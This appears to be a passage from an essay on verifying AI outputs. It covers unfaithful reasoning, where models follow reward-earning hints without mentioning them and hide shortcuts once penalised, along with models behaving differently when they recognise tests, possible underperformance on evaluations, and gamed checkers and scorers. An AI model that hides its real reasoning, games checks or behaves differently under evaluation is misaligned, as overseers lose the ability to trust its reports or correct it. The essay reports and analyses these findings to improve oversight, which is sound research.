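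Chen and colleagues also trained a model on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in five of the six set-ups it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. Someone who read only its reasoning would have seen arguments for wrong answers and no sign of why the model gave them.

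However, these hints were very easy to use, since a model can follow a professor's opinion without writing anything down. Later in 2025, METR ran similar experiments with hints that took several steps to decode. The models could hardly use these hints without writing out the steps, and they nearly always wrote them out, so a reader could see where the answer came from. Stated reasoning therefore seems to be good evidence of work that a model has to do in writing, but poor evidence of influences that don't require any.

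Training can also make a model's written reasoning worse evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts less openly, but that did not mean it took fewer.

A record of a system's actions is often more useful than its stated reasons. Jain's auditor could see that Opus had opened a page containing the fix, whatever the model wrote about its intentions. Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) similarly found in *EvilGenie* that AI judges were very good at detecting clear exploits in programming tasks. But a record of actions shows only what happened between steps, so an auditor has nothing to examine when a model produces an answer in a single step.

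### What interpretability adds

Interpretability researchers can sometimes find out what happened within a step. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one, which did not match what they had traced.

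In another case, the team gave the model a hard calculation and an answer the user claimed to have found. The model wrote out steps that led to the user's answer, but the team's tracing showed that it had chosen an intermediate number by working backwards from that answer. Someone reading only the written steps would have seen an ordinary calculation. The researchers could also alter the patterns they had found and see whether the output changed, which is better evidence of a cause than anything the model wrote.

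The team reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only part of the computation. Such partial explanations can refute some stated explanations, but they are far from enough to confirm that nothing else affected an output.

The most direct tool for finding latent knowledge is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the numbers inside a network. Researchers have tested probes on language models that they had trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. On those questions, the models' own answers were worse at separating true statements from false ones. Probes trained on questions without the name recovered 89 per cent of that lost ability, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used for training.

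So a network can contain the right answer while giving the wrong one, and people can sometimes extract it. But the researchers knew all the answers and had introduced the fault themselves. A probe also learns from labels that people provide, so it has the same problem as the reporter in the diamond story. It might find the pattern for "this is true" or the pattern for "people would call this true", and people can't tell which it found by testing it on questions they can answer.

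If developers train a system until a probe no longer flags a problem, the probe also becomes a check that the system can exploit. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want a procedure that would never approve an unsafe system. That requires a w of zero in the earlier calculation, and no interpretability method comes close. Interpretability can still be useful as a second source of evidence if developers don't use it as a training target.

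### When a system can tell that it is being tested

A good record in tests is weaker evidence if the system can tell tests from ordinary work. The clues that reveal a test may be accidental. Jain describes a task about a bug from 2019 in a program that was also installed on the test machine. The installed copy was newer than the fix, so the model couldn't reproduce the bug. It concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and started searching for the solution.

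METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) raises the possibility that capable models may hold back on some evaluations. Models could also do better in tests than elsewhere. Suppose a system writes correct programs 99 per cent of the time when it detects signs of a test, and 95 per cent of the time otherwise. A tester who runs 10,000 tests will measure the 99 per cent rate precisely, but running another 10,000 won't move her estimate closer to 95 per cent, because the system behaves differently in tests than in the cases she cares about.

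Recognising a test does not always change what a system does. Gui found that some models noted they were in a closed test environment and kept looking for the answer anyway. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find out whether it affected the model's behaviour. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, so part of its good record had depended on recognising them, which the tests alone could not have shown.

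The engineer can largely avoid this problem with the new code, because an ordinary program doesn't check whether it is being tested unless somebody has written it to. She can't assume the same of the AI system that wrote the code. The system's record on her company's real work, including errors found later, is better evidence than its score on a public test.

### The case for better checks and later outcomes

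Many engineers would reply that this is an argument for better checks. When Cursor and Poolside discovered that models could look up the fixes, they removed the fixes. When AlphaEvolve bunched the polygon's vertices together, the mathematicians changed the scorer. They could make these changes without finding out what the system was trying to do.

The results can be excellent when the scorer is sound. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could probably have obtained any one of the AlphaEvolve results in a few months, but his team got comparable results in a day or two, often outside their own fields. Anyone can verify such a construction without knowing anything about the search. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that acceptance by a reliable evaluator is strong evidence, but notes that such evaluators exist only for some parts of science.

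People can also use AI to strengthen checks. In *Verify the Verifier* (2026), a language model searched records of chip designs that had passed their tests and flagged behaviour that contradicted the specification. Each finding then had to be confirmed by a formal check. This process found 41 faults that the tests had missed in four components of OpenTitan, an open-source chip project, and the model raised no false alarms on the unmodified designs. The hardest part was stating each suspected fault precisely enough for the formal check.

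This reply works well where somebody can write down everything that matters, but less well where people only think they have. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of the official checkers for 82 tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam. For 27 tasks, the auditors produced either a wrong output that the checker accepted or a right one that it rejected. Of the faults that survived their review, 91 made a checker too lenient and 29 made one too strict. One checker was supposed to confirm that a program carried out a statistical analysis, but it only searched the program's text for certain phrases, so a program could pass by including them in a single line that never ran.

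Adding checks also helps less when they miss the same errors. On the harder task above, 10 correct programs and 100 wrong ones passed. A second check that caught 99 of the wrong ones would raise the share of passing programs that are correct from 9 to 91 per cent. If it caught only 50, the share would be 17 per cent. Lynch and Rosenfeld found that adding hidden tests to AI judges helped very little, although such tests revealed a great deal in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because Lynch and Rosenfeld used short competition problems, which have fewer parts that can fail to work together.

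Later outcomes can reveal errors that the checks missed. The owner of the diamond can walk into the vault and take it to a jeweller. If it is a fake, she learns that the plan failed, and developers can train the next system on that case. This works when people discover failures soon and the damage is limited. A bank that discovers a wrong balance can correct it, but the diamond's owner may never recover her diamond. Training on such cases could also teach a system to produce plans that satisfy the jeweller whether or not the diamond is safe.

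The case for verifying output without looking at the system's reasoning is strongest for programs, proofs and constructions, and weakest for plans with effects that are hard to observe or undo. This weakness is close to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky claimed, since they were concerned with systems that act in unforeseen situations. They seem to go too far in treating inspection of the system as a substitute for checking its behaviour. Inspection is currently less reliable than checking behaviour, so people who need more assurance than checks can give may have to do without the plan.

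### An experiment that would settle part of it

The two sides disagree about whether evidence from inside a system helps people recognise wrong outputs after they have made the checks as good as they can. Researchers could measure whether it does.

Researchers could choose programming tasks for which they have a complete formal check and keep that check secret. An AI system would search for programs that pass an ordinary test suite, first briefly and then for much longer. One team of judges would see the programs that passed and could write further tests. A second team would also see the system's stated reasoning and a record of its actions. A third would have all of this plus interpretability tools. Each team would estimate the probability that each program was correct, and the researchers would use the secret check to calculate a Brier score for those estimates.

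If the third team scored no better than the first, better checks would be enough for tasks like these. If its advantage grew as the searches got longer, that would support looking inside the system, because a pass should be the weakest evidence of correctness in long searches, according to the calculation. The second team's results would show how much of any advantage came from reading alone, which takes much less work.

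Such an experiment can use only tasks that have a complete check, and the dispute is mostly about tasks that don't. Researchers could get closer to those tasks by testing plans that take months to succeed or fail, such as plans to shorten a hospital's waiting list. The judges would give their probabilities at the start, before anyone could check the result. The hospital would have to count how many patients were treated, because a plan could also shorten the list by removing names from it.
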